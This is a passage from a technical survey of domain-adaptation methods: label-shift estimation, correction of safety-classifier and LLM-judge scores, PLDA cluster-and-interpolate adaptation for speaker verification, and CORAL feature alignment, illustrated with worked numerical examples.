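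Leong reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With 32 dimensions, coverage under temporal shift rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma, both near their levels before the shift. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Llama Guard's effective sample size at 32 dimensions was only 19.6, so the cut-off for 90% coverage depended on the equivalent of about two calibration prompts in the upper tail.

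This is good evidence that the weights can collapse without warning, but weaker evidence that the remedy makes a classifier more useful. A set that contains both labels always covers the true one, so a system can reach high coverage by abstaining on nearly every input. Leong did not measure set sizes or how often the system abstained, and measured the gain from 32 dimensions on only one of the three shifts.

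Every calibration prompt was harmless and every shifted prompt was harmful, so the change was also not a pure covariate shift. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones, so the theory behind weighted conformal prediction gives no reason to expect the right coverage here. Leong also changed several details of the standard method, including giving the new prompt a fixed weight. When all the calibration weights are 0.1, the fixed weight alone raises the cut-off from about the 90th to the 93rd percentile of the calibration values, which accounts for at least part of the small coverage gains among the collapsed classifiers.

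### Estimating changed class proportions

Under label shift, the weight of an example depends only on its class: w(y) = p_target(y) / p_source(y). Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier during an outbreak, when more patients are ill but the X-rays of ill patients look the same as before. However, p_target(y) is unknown because nobody has labelled the target data.

They estimate it from how often an existing classifier predicts each class. With two classes, the method needs the classifier's *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of positives it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of negatives it flags. Labelled source data that the classifier did not train on give both. The derivation has three steps:

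1. A fixed classifier's output depends only on the input. Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so the TPR and FPR are the same in the target.
2. If π is the share of positives in the target, the flagged share is TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).
3. Solving for π gives π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a safety classifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and it flags 18% of target prompts. The estimated share of harmful prompts is (0.18 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 10%. At that share, flagged harmful prompts and flagged harmless prompts each make up 9% of all target prompts, so half of the flags are wrong.

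An operator can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining it or changing the ranking of prompts. If half of the source prompts were harmful and 10% are now, the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for harmful prompts and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for harmless ones. A prompt that had an 80% probability of being harmful in the source now has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8), or about 31%, the same fall as in the phrase example in the first section. To flag only prompts that are more likely harmful than not, the operator would raise the threshold on the original probability from 50% to 90%.

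With more classes, the two rates become a *confusion matrix* C, whose entries give the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true class. If μ lists how often the classifier predicts each class in the target, then μ = C w, so the weights are w = C⁻¹ μ. Besides label shift, this requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that C has an inverse. Leong's calibration prompts would fail the first condition because none was harmful. With two classes, C has an inverse whenever both classes occur in the source and the TPR differs from the FPR, so even an inaccurate classifier can give a correct estimate from enough data.

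A poor classifier makes the estimate much noisier, because the formula divides any sampling error in the flagged share by TPR − FPR. With 1,000 target prompts, 10% of them harmful, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the standard error is about 16 points, which makes an estimate of 10% nearly useless. Uncertainty about the TPR and FPR adds to both figures. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that similarly grows as the smallest singular value of C, a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes, approaches zero. Their algorithm leaves all weights at 1 if this value is too small.

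The formula can also give impossible estimates. If the classifier flags only 8% of target prompts, the estimated harmful share is −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which is reasonable for small samples. In a large sample, a negative estimate is evidence against label shift, because any mix of the two source classes would produce a flagged share between 10% and 90%.

A more sensitive check uses a statistical test to compare the target inputs with the source inputs weighted by the estimated w(y). If label shift holds, the two should have the same distribution. A clear mismatch rules out label shift, although the distributions can also match when label shift does not hold.

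The formula assumes label shift, so without such a check it gives wrong estimates under other kinds of shift. If new wording raises the FPR from 0.1 to 0.2 and the harmful share stays at 10%, the classifier flags 27% of prompts and the formula gives a harmful share of about 21%. Rewriting English posts in Tamil-English similarly caused more wrong flags without changing how many posts were hateful. If an attacker lowers the TPR, the formula underestimates the harmful share. Lipton and colleagues tested their estimator on handwritten digits and small photographs after altering the class proportions themselves, so their good results apply when label shift holds and don't measure how often it does.

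The matrix also requires a fixed list of classes. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) estimates the ratio p_target(y) / p_source(y) when the label is continuous.

### Using probabilities instead of flags

Counting flags treats a prompt with a 51% probability of being harmful the same as one with 99%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) introduced a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an example of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden labels and updating a model with them:

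1. Start with the class proportions of the source.
2. Adjust each target input's class probabilities to the current proportions, using the same correction that turned 80% into 31%.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target inputs to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

Suppose half the source prompts are harmful, and the classifier assigns a 90% probability of harm to the prompts it flags and 10% to the rest. If it flags 18% of target prompts, the first average is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4%. Further rounds give 16.2%, 13.2% and 11.7%, and the estimate converges to 10%, the same result as from the confusion matrix.

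EM needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that 90% of the source prompts given a probability of 90% are harmful. Suppose the same classifier is overconfident and gives 99% and 1% instead. The flags are the same, so the confusion-matrix estimate is still 10%, but EM now converges to about 17%. Garg and colleagues show in a similar two-score example that EM's error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the calibration error. They also prove that EM finds the correct proportions, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix is invertible.

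Neural networks often give badly calibrated probabilities, and without recalibration EM can do worse than the confusion matrix method. Garg and colleagues tested EM with recalibrated probabilities on synthetic data and two standard image collections, and its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion matrix method. They attribute the advantage to the information lost when a confusion matrix reduces probabilities to a few categories. When they calibrated EM's probabilities with the confusion matrix itself, the two methods performed about equally well.

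EM is therefore the better choice when a classifier gives good probabilities and there is enough labelled source data to recalibrate them. The confusion-matrix method also works for systems that return only a verdict, as many language-model judges do.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A developer who uses a language-model judge to mark responses as correct or incorrect usually reports the share that passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

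corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity*, the share of correct responses that the judge passes, is the TPR. *Specificity*, the share of incorrect responses that the judge fails, is 1 − FPR. Replacing specificity with 1 − FPR turns the formula into the label-shift formula, with "correct" as the positive class.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model answers half of its questions correctly, the judge passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the judge passes 48%. The uncorrected scores overstate both models' accuracy and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 12. For a model that is right more than 75% of the time, this judge's score would be too low.

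To find the two error rates, the developer needs a calibration set with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare five estimators under label shift, where the share of correct responses differs between the calibration and test sets but the judge's two error rates stay the same. In the table, the judge has the error rates above, the true pass rate is 25% in the calibration set and 50% in the test set, and both sets are large enough to ignore sampling error.

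| Estimator | Calculation | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Judge's pass rate on the test set | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 60% |
| Calibration only | Human pass rate on the calibration set | True pass rate | 25% |
| Difference | Judge's pass rate on the test set, plus the human rate minus the judge's rate on the calibration set | Average gap between human and judge | 40% |
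| Conditional calibration | For each verdict, the share of such responses that humans passed, averaged over the test verdicts | Chance that a given verdict is right | 32% |
| Misclassification-adjusted | The formula above | Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

The difference estimator is used in *prediction-powered inference*, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. It fails here because the judge's scores are too high mainly for incorrect responses, and the calibration set contains a higher proportion of them than the test set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ran a simulation with a true pass rate of 50% in the test set and pass rates from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only the misclassification-adjusted estimator stayed unbiased across that range.

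Their proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that the error rates are known exactly. Estimating the rates from a finite calibration set leaves some bias, which shrinks as the set grows. The estimator can also be noisier than the alternatives, so one of them may be more accurate when the true pass rate has not changed.

The noise is considerable in practice. The researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The researchers split the data at random into calibration and test sets, so these tests did not involve a shift. The evidence on shift comes from the argument and the simulation.

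More categories make the noise worse because the confusion matrix has more entries to estimate. In a simulation with 1,000 papers rated on a six-point scale, 250 papers were truly "weak accept", but the judge counted 312 on average. Correction brought the average down to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

A developer who can pay for new human labels may do better to have people label the test responses directly. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the researchers' formula implies that both must be above about 85% before the corrected score is less noisy than a human-only score from the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini met the threshold on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison does not apply to an operator who has an old calibration set and cannot get new labels.

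Such an operator depends entirely on the judge's error rates staying the same, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt can change them. They suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. This helps only if the calibration set contains labelled examples of each group. The reward model in the first section accepted many more of the same responses in Ukrainian than in English. If its error rates were estimated from English data alone, the formula would show a rise of at least 44 percentage points in the share of good responses.

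## Clustering target data and interpolating with source statistics

Reweighting reuses the source labels, so it only works if source and target share the same classes. This usually rules it out for speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, for example when a bank compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the account holder. Each speaker is a class, and the target speakers are different people from the source speakers, so the ratio p_target(y) / p_source(y) has no use. However, a model of how much people's voices differ from one another, and how much one person's recordings differ from call to call, can carry over.

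Two 2014 papers with overlapping teams developed a way to adapt that model without labels: *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for I-Vector Speaker Recognition* (Garcia-Romero, McCree and colleagues) and *Unsupervised Clustering Approaches for Domain Adaptation in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Shum, Reynolds and colleagues). Both use the clustering and interpolation method outlined in the first section, treating each cluster as one speaker.

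### Scoring a pair of recordings with PLDA

Both papers turn each recording into an *i-vector*, a list of 600 numbers that summarises how it sounds, whatever its length. They then score pairs of i-vectors with *probabilistic linear discriminant analysis* (PLDA), which models each vector as a sum:

recording's vector = overall mean + speaker part + distortion part

The speaker part is the same in all of a person's recordings. The distortion part comes from the telephone, the background noise and anything else that changes between calls. PLDA assumes that both parts have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The *across-class covariance* describes how much the speaker parts vary, and the *within-class covariance* describes how much the distortion parts vary. Estimating the two separately normally requires speaker labels, ideally with several recordings of each person over different telephones.

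The score for a pair of recordings is a log-likelihood ratio:

score = ln [ p(both vectors | same speaker) / p(both vectors | different speakers) ]

A positive score favours the same speaker. To see how the covariances affect it, replace the 600 numbers with a single number x, measured from the overall mean. Let W be the within variance, B the across variance and T = B + W the total. Each recording has variance T under either hypothesis. Two recordings of one speaker also share the speaker part, so they have covariance B, while recordings of different speakers have covariance 0. *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification* (2022) gives the same structure for full vectors. For one number, the score works out as

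score = ln T − ½ ln(T² − B²) + ½ [ (x₁² + x₂²) / T − (T(x₁² + x₂²) − 2B x₁x₂) / (T² − B²) ]

With W = 1 and B = 4, recordings at 3 and 1 score 0.07, and recordings at 1 and −1 score −0.29. Both pairs are 2 apart, but the recordings in the first pair are on the same side of the average, which is less likely to happen by chance if the speakers differ.

The score also depends on how much distortion the model allows for. Recordings at 2.5 and 0.5 score −0.09 if W = 1 and B = 4, but 0.09 if W = 2 and B = 3. The score for this pair would slightly favour "different speakers" under a model trained on clean telephone lines, and "same speaker" under a model that fits noisier lines.

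### The cluster-and-interpolate algorithm

The method has six steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the vectors and rescale them so that the target data vary equally in every direction (*whitening*), then scale each vector to length 1. This takes no labels.
2. Score every pair of target recordings with the source PLDA model.
3. Start with each recording in its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two most similar clusters.
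4. Stop when the evidence no longer favours a shared speaker.
5. Treat each cluster as a speaker and estimate the within and across covariances from the clusters.
6. Interpolate each covariance with its source value.

Step 3 is *agglomerative hierarchical clustering*, which avoids comparing every possible grouping. Ten recordings can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The similarity of two clusters is the average score over all pairs with one recording in each. For example, if recordings a and b score 5, a and c score −1, and b and c score −3, the algorithm first merges a and b. The new cluster's similarity to c is then −2.

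Garcia-Romero and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors in each cluster and scoring those averages. Averaging the pairwise scores instead gave cleaner clusters, and it took less computation because those scores need to be computed only once. Both versions led to similar recognition accuracy.

Step 4 needs a threshold, and zero on the source model's scale may be wrong because the new conditions can shift all the scores. *Unsupervised calibration* fits two Gaussians with equal variance to the unlabelled pair scores, one for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. Because the variances are equal, the log-likelihood ratio between the Gaussians is zero halfway between their means, and merging stops when the best available similarity falls below that point. If the means are 4 and −8, the threshold is −2, so c in the example would be a borderline case.

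This is the cluster assumption from the second section applied to pairs, and it requires the two groups of scores to correspond to same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. The same-speaker group is also very small. The target set in the 2014 experiments has about 665 million pairs, and only about one in 4,200 would share a speaker if every speaker had made the same number of calls.

For step 5, an expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between inferring each cluster's speaker part and re-estimating the two covariances. Step 6 then combines the estimates:

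within_adapted = α_within × within_clusters + (1 − α_within) × within_source

across_adapted = α_across × across_clusters + (1 − α_across) × across_source

The *interpolation weight* alpha (α) is the share of the interpolated value that comes from the target clusters. An α of 0 leaves the source value unchanged, and an α of 1 uses only the value from the target clusters, though the source model still affects the result because it determined those clusters. Garcia-Romero and colleagues used a single α for both covariances, while Shum and colleagues used a separate α for each.

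The interpolation needs only the two source covariances, not the source recordings. But the experiments also whitened the source vectors with target statistics before training the first PLDA model, so the full method still needs those vectors.

### A scalar example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They describe a system whose vectors have only one dimension.

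| Estimate | Within variance | Across variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| True target | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Imperfect target clusters | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Interpolated, α_within = 0.8 and α_across = 0.4 | 2.44 | 3.28 | 5.72 |

The interpolated within variance is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.44, and the interpolated across variance is 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.28. Both are closer to the true target values than the source or cluster values are.

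Clustering overestimates the within variance because some clusters contain several speakers. Suppose one speaker has recordings at 0 and 2 and another has recordings at 2 and 4. Each has a within variance of 1, and their averages, 1 and 3, have a variance of 1. If the algorithm merges the two speakers, the cluster has an average of 2 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2, because the difference between the speakers now counts as variation within one speaker. The total variance is 2 either way, so the across variance is underestimated by the same amount.

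Splitting a speaker across clusters has the opposite effect. If the first speaker's recordings at 0 and 2 end up in separate clusters, the difference between two calls by the same person counts as a difference between people.

Interpolation works in the example because the source within variance is too low and the clusters' is too high. An interpolated value always lies between its two inputs, so if both were too low, no weight could give a more accurate value than the higher one.

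The unlabelled recordings determine the total variance of 5, but dividing it into within and across variance is difficult. *Generalized domain adaptation framework for parametric back-end in speaker recognition* (Wang, Okabe and colleagues, 2023) explains that unlabelled data give only the total covariance directly. Clustering supplies a guess at the split, which is only as good as the clusters. Some methods, such as CORAL+, adapt PLDA from the total without clustering, and the next section covers them.

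Separate weights can also change the total, here raising it to 5.72. A single weight of 5/9 would keep the total at 5 and give exactly the true values, but only because the example was built that way, and the unlabelled recordings provide no way to identify that weight.

### The 2013–2014 domain adaptation challenge

At a Johns Hopkins University workshop in summer 2013, researchers worked on a test of such methods that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had designed. The source data were 33,039 labelled recordings of 3,114 speakers from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls. The target data were 36,470 recordings of 3,790 speakers from speaker recognition evaluations that the US standards agency NIST ran between 2004 and 2008. Participants could use the target recordings but not their speaker labels. The test set had 7,169 same-speaker pairs and 408,950 different-speaker pairs, drawn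 from telephone calls in NIST's 2010 evaluation, SRE10.

Garcia-Romero and colleagues got an equal error rate (EER) of 5.55% with the source covariances and 2.32% with covariances from the true target labels. Clustering and interpolation recovered 85% of that gap, for an EER of about 2.8%. The 5.55% baseline already included target whitening, a simple adjustment that needs no clustering and had lowered the EER from about 6.9%.

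The two sets looked similar, with around ten calls per speaker in each. Shum and colleagues found that differences in speakers' ages and languages did not seem to explain the gap, even though Switchboard is all English and the target contains more than 20 languages. The age of the source recordings mattered more. Covariances from Switchboard's two mobile-phone collections, from 1999 and 2000, gave an EER of 4.67%. Adding a 1997 collection lowered it to 3.51%, but adding the remaining, mostly older collections raised it to 5.54%. The researchers suspected that the move from landlines to mobile phones was the cause, but had not analysed the recordings' metadata in enough detail to confirm it.

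They also tried selecting the source recordings that most resembled the target, a crude form of the reweighting in the previous section. This improved on the 5.54% but never reached 3.51%. Once they added clustering and interpolation, using all of Switchboard worked best.

Estimating the number of speakers was harder. Unsupervised calibration stopped at 2,911 clusters, 23% below the true 3,790. Garcia-Romero and colleagues also tried choosing the grouping with the highest *marginal likelihood*, the one under which the PLDA model makes the recordings most probable. This gave 9,300 clusters. They attributed the overestimate to the source parameters, to an approximation prone to overfitting, and to PLDA's assumption that a speaker's recordings are independent once the speaker part is fixed. Several calls from the same phone violate that assumption.

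An error of 23% did little harm. Shum and colleagues found that too few clusters hurt recognition less than too many. In their run on the full target set, stopping at 3,196 clusters gave an EER of 2.53%, slightly better than the 2.58% from the true number. They suggested that merging speakers adds uncertainty to the within covariance, which happens to help. It could help because, as in the scalar example, the source model underestimates the within variance and merging raises it.

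Shum and colleagues also repeatedly drew 1,000 target speakers at random and told the algorithm how many there were. The average EERs show how much interpolation contributed:

| How target recordings were grouped | Target covariances only (α = 1) | Best interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 3.16% | 2.55% |
| True speaker labels | 2.77% | 2.37% |

Interpolation helped even when the labels were correct, so it does more than compensate for clustering errors. The source data also reduce noise in the estimate of the across-speaker covariance. For 600-dimensional vectors, that matrix has up to 180,300 distinct entries, and 1,000 speakers is a small sample for estimating them.

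Interpolation also narrowed the differences between clustering methods. Infomap, which groups recordings by simulating random walks between them, assigned 18.2% of recordings to the wrong speaker, compared with 7.4% for agglomerative clustering. Interpolation lowered Infomap's EER from 3.45% to 2.71% and reduced how far it trailed agglomerative clustering from 0.29 to 0.16 points.

Shum and colleagues describe their best system as within 15% of one with all speaker labels. This figure compares final error rates (their EER of 2.58% is 16% higher than 2.23%, the best EER with true labels). The 85% in the other paper is instead a share of the gap between the unadapted and fully labelled systems.

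### Interpolation weights chosen with test labels

Both teams chose alpha using the test set's labels. Shum and colleagues tried six values for each weight, 36 combinations in all, and reported the lowest EER. On the full target set, the best weights were 0.8 for the within covariance and 0.4 for the across covariance. The 2.55% and the 85% are therefore the best the method could achieve with well-chosen weights, and an operator without labels could not count on matching them.

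The bias is probably small on this data. Averaging over ten random sets of 1,000 speakers, Shum and colleagues found that a within weight of 0.4 to 0.8 and an across weight of 0 to 0.4 generally gave an EER within 10% of the best. A follow-up by Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues (2014), *Improving Speaker Recognition Performance in the Domain Adaptation Challenge*, fixed both weights at 0.7 without tuning and got an EER of 2.72%. They skipped tuning because labelled experiments on the same challenge had already shown that the exact value mattered little, so their result does not show that 0.7 is safe for another pair of domains. A later section covers how to choose such settings without labels.

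There are two reasons to expect a higher weight for the within covariance. In his conference talk, archived by SuperLectures, Shum agreed with a questioner that it needed the most adapting, because the telephone channels had changed more than the population of speakers. It is also easier to estimate, because every recording contributes to it, while each speaker contributes only one speaker part to the across covariance.

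### Why more recordings stopped helping

With true labels, the EER kept falling as the number of target speakers grew. With clusters, Garcia-Romero and colleagues found that it levelled off at about 1,000 speakers. They ran two further experiments to find out why:

- Stopping at the true number of clusters did not remove the plateau, so the stopping rule was not the cause.
- Clustering with PLDA parameters from the labelled target data did remove it. The cause was therefore the use of source parameters to decide which recordings belonged together.

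Shum and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Going from 1,000 to 3,790 speakers lowered the EER from 2.37% to 2.23% with true labels, but left it almost unchanged with clusters, at 2.55% and 2.58%.

More recordings reduce random error in the covariances but do not correct a systematic error in the clusters. If the source model underestimates the effect of a mobile connection, it will keep separating people's mobile calls from their landline calls even with more recordings. A larger set also contains more people with similar voices, and Shum and colleagues found that clustering errors increased with the number of speakers.

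The adapted model can be used to cluster the data again, and the process repeated, but evidence that this helps is mixed. Garcia-Romero and colleagues expected it to close much of the remaining gap, but in their follow-up, Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues found that further rounds brought no improvement over the first. Shum and colleagues reported that it helped within five rounds in small pilot experiments.

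The follow-up improved the starting model by replacing part of the i-vector system with a neural network trained on transcribed Switchboard speech. This lowered the EER after adaptation from 2.72% to 2.09%, better than the 2.32% that the older system achieved with target labels. The paper reports that the better starting model produced better clusters, and that the share of the gap recovered rose from about 85% to over 90% on two cost measures that penalise false acceptances heavily. By EER, the recovered share was about 90% for both systems, so most of the drop in EER may come from better vectors rather than better clusters.

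### When recordings cluster by handset

The method relies on the source model to group each person's recordings. To see what happens if it can't, suppose every target speaker calls equally often from two types of handset, and each vector has two dimensions, one for voice and one for handset. Voice varies as in the source, with a within-speaker variance of 1 and an across-speaker variance of 3. The handset value is 2 for one type and −2 for the other.

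A person's handset value changes from call to call and reveals nothing about who is speaking. The true within variance for the handset dimension is therefore 4, and the across variance is 0. In the source data, however, phones differed less and people mostly kept to their own, so the source model has a within variance of 1 and an across variance of 1 for this dimension. Under this model, the average scores for the four kinds of target pair are:

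| | Same handset type | Different handset types |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Different speakers | −0.1 | −2.7 |

Two different speakers on the same type of handset score higher on average than one speaker on two types, so agglomerative clustering will tend to merge different speakers before it merges one speaker's calls from both types. Calibration doesn't prevent this. Nearly all pairs involve different speakers, so the scores form two large groups, with same-handset pairs centred on −0.1 and different-handset pairs centred on −2.7. With the threshold halfway between them, at −1.4, merging can continue until only two clusters remain, one per handset type.

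Estimating the covariances from these two clusters reverses the roles of voice and handset. All the variation in voice falls within the clusters, and all the variation in handset falls between them. With the same weights as before, 0.8 and 0.4, interpolation gives:

| Parameter | Truth | Source | Clusters | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, within | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Voice, across | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
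| Handset, within | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Handset, across | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

Adaptation has moved all four parameters further from their true values. A change of speaker now lowers the average score by only 0.2, down from 1.3, while a change of handset type lowers it by 19, up from 2.7. The system now mainly detects differences between handsets instead of speakers. Repeating the procedure would worsen the problem, because the adapted model separates the handsets even more strongly.

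An operator could easily spot this extreme case, since two clusters are far too few for thousands of callers. A milder version, in which each speaker's calls form one cluster per handset, is harder to notice because each cluster contains only one speaker and the number of clusters looks plausible. But no cluster spans two handsets, so the within covariance omits the variation between handsets, which adaptation most needed to capture.

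The 2014 challenge was much easier than this. On average, target speakers used 2.8 telephones, but in the 1,000-speaker experiments each speaker's calls were spread over only 1.2 clusters. The source model could usually match speakers across phones before it was adapted. In his talk, Shum showed that telephone and microphone recordings lie much further apart than the two telephone collections. He called this a potentially harder problem but said early results were better than the picture suggested.

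### Later work on clustering and iteration

Later researchers kept the basic idea but changed the clustering or how they used the clusters. *Information Theoretic Clustering for Unsupervised Domain-Adaptation* (Dey, Madikeri and Motlicek, 2016) used a different clustering criterion. *Domain Adaptation of PLDA Models in Broadcast Diarization* (Viñals, Ortega et al., 2017) applied pseudo-speaker labels to working out who speaks when in television programmes, and reported a 25% relative improvement over an unadapted system. *Improving Robustness of Speaker Recognition to New Conditions Using Unlabeled Data* (Castan, McLaren et al., 2017) used clusters to calibrate the scores. *Adaptation Strategy and Clustering from Scratch for New Domains of Speaker Recognition* (Bousquet and Rouvier, 2020) proposed a clustering method that needs no annotated target recordings to start from, and reported a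 gain similar to that of methods that do.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Gender-Aware PLDA Mixture Models* (Li and Mak, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for repeated clustering. The source data was mainly English telephone speech, and the test data was Cantonese and Tagalog calls from NIST's 2016 evaluation. In each round, Li and Mak scored unlabelled recordings from the evaluation's development set, grouped them into 180 clusters with *spectral clustering*, which uses the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, and retrained PLDA on the clusters alone. The test EER fell from 18.72% after the first round to 12.73% after the fifth, then rose to 13.34% by the seventh.

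This shift was much larger than the one in the 2013–2014 challenge, so the first model probably left more for later rounds to correct. The EER also rose after round five, so someone has to decide when to stop. Li and Mak had a labelled development set on which the EER was also lowest in round five, but an operator with no labels would have no such set to check.

Interpolation also helped less when the process was repeated. After a single round of agglomerative clustering, mixing in the source covariances with a weight of 0.5 lowered the EER from 16.37% to 14.12%. With repeated spectral clustering, it lowered the EER only from 12.73% to 12.60% and made the evaluation's cost measure slightly worse. The clustering method differed too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition.

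### Whether current speaker systems still use it

The 2014 recipe is no longer standard, mainly because many systems have replaced PLDA with *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two neural-network embeddings. Cosine similarity has no within or across covariance, so there is nothing to interpolate. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) points out a drawback of cosine scoring: it has no parameters to adapt to new conditions.

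Cosine scoring began to outperform PLDA after the embeddings improved. Training losses that separate different speakers by a fixed margin also pull each speaker's recordings closer together, which leaves less distortion for PLDA to model. *THUEE system description for NIST 2020 SRE CTS challenge* (2022) reports that PLDA outperformed cosine scoring when the network was small, but cosine scoring did better as the network grew and its training improved. In *Build a SRE Challenge System* (2022), cosine scoring had an EER of 1.06% on a standard test of celebrity interviews, compared with 1.63% for PLDA.

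Those tests resembled the training data. Peng, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Covariance Regularization for Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, also found that cosine scoring beat PLDA on matched data, but PLDA did better on Chinese recordings from 11 genres, such as interviews and singing. On those recordings, cosine scoring had an EER of 12.02%, and PLDA trained on labelled target recordings had 10.25%. Interpolating the across covariance with a fixed, simple matrix lowered PLDA's EER to 9.44%. Adapting PLDA can therefore still help after a large shift, although these gains came from target labels.

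Peng and colleagues also tested a version that infers the speaker groups itself. On the interviews, its EER barely changed, from 10.21% with recordings from 10 speakers to 10.14% with 200, while the EER of ordinary PLDA with labels fell from 20.77% to 8.28%. This resembles the 2014 plateau, but wrong groups cannot be the only cause, because the results were nearly as flat when the method started from the true labels.

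Clustering can also adapt a system that uses cosine scoring. *A Simple Unsupervised Knowledge-Free Domain Adaptation for Speaker Recognition* (2024) clusters the target embeddings, rescales them so that the variance within clusters is the same in every direction, and compares them by cosine similarity. It uses no source statistics. The paper reports that this outperformed several more complex methods when a model trained mostly on English was applied to Chinese speech. The method assumes that speakers remain well separated in the new conditions and that the shift mainly moves and stretches the embeddings. If the recordings clustered by handset instead of by speaker, the rescaling would magnify the differences between handsets, because the handset would hardly vary within a cluster.

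*Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of the dominant approach. The team compared embedding networks for NIST's 2024 evaluation, which included Tunisian Arabic and North African French, and scored them by cosine similarity. With a network of similar size, first training on YouTube recordings of about 111,000 speakers lowered the EER from 10.41% to 7.59%, and longer training segments lowered it further to 6.47%. The team chose cosine scoring to compare the networks, so these results do not show which scoring methods its full competition system used.

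Clustering now plays a larger part in training the embedding network itself. *Enhancing Self-Supervised Speaker Verification Using Similarity-Connected Graphs and GCN* (2025) describes the usual two stages, in which a network first learns features from unlabelled speech and a clustering algorithm then groups those features to produce pseudo-labels for further training. Wrong pseudo-labels can degrade the network, and this kind of training has no source covariance to limit their effect. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) surveys other ways to limit it, including giving more weight to reliable labels, updating the clusters during training, and discarding recordings whose label changes from one segment to the next.

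## Matching the means and covariances of source and target features

Clustering divides the target's total variance into within-speaker and across-speaker parts, but this split can be badly wrong when recordings group by handset rather than by speaker. Simpler methods skip clustering. They compute only statistics that need no labels, such as the mean and covariance of the inputs, and then transform the features or the model until source and target match. They don't label target inputs, even provisionally, but they assume that the statistics changed because of the new conditions and not because the classes now occur in different proportions.

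### CORAL: whitening and recolouring

Subtracting each domain's own mean from its features removes any difference in means. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, deal with the difference in covariance that remains. Their method, *correlation alignment* (CORAL), replaces each source vector x with

x′ = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) x

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) whitens the source features, making them uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. Multiplying by C_T^(1/2) then *recolours* them with the target's variances and correlations, so the transformed vectors x′ have covariance C_T. Each vector keeps its source label, so the developer can train a classifier on the transformed vectors and apply it to the target.

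If the features are uncorrelated in both source and target, CORAL only rescales them. With source variances of 4 and 1 and target variances of 1 and 9, it halves the first feature and triples the second. Rescaling each feature separately is not enough when the source and target correlations differ, because it leaves correlations unchanged.

Sun and colleagues add 1 to every variance before computing the square roots, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 features estimated from 795 images has no inverse. The transformation took less than a minute on a laptop. They advise against whitening both domains instead, because the two sets of features probably vary in different directions.

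Many transformations would give the source features the target covariance, C_T. Any rotation between the whitening and the recolouring leaves the result equal to C_T, and Wang and colleagues describe one such alternative for speaker data. For example, multiplying a single feature centred on zero by −1 keeps its variance the same but swaps a class at +1 with a class at −1. CORAL adds no extra rotation, which is sensible if the new conditions only stretch the features moderately, but that can't be confirmed from the covariances alone.

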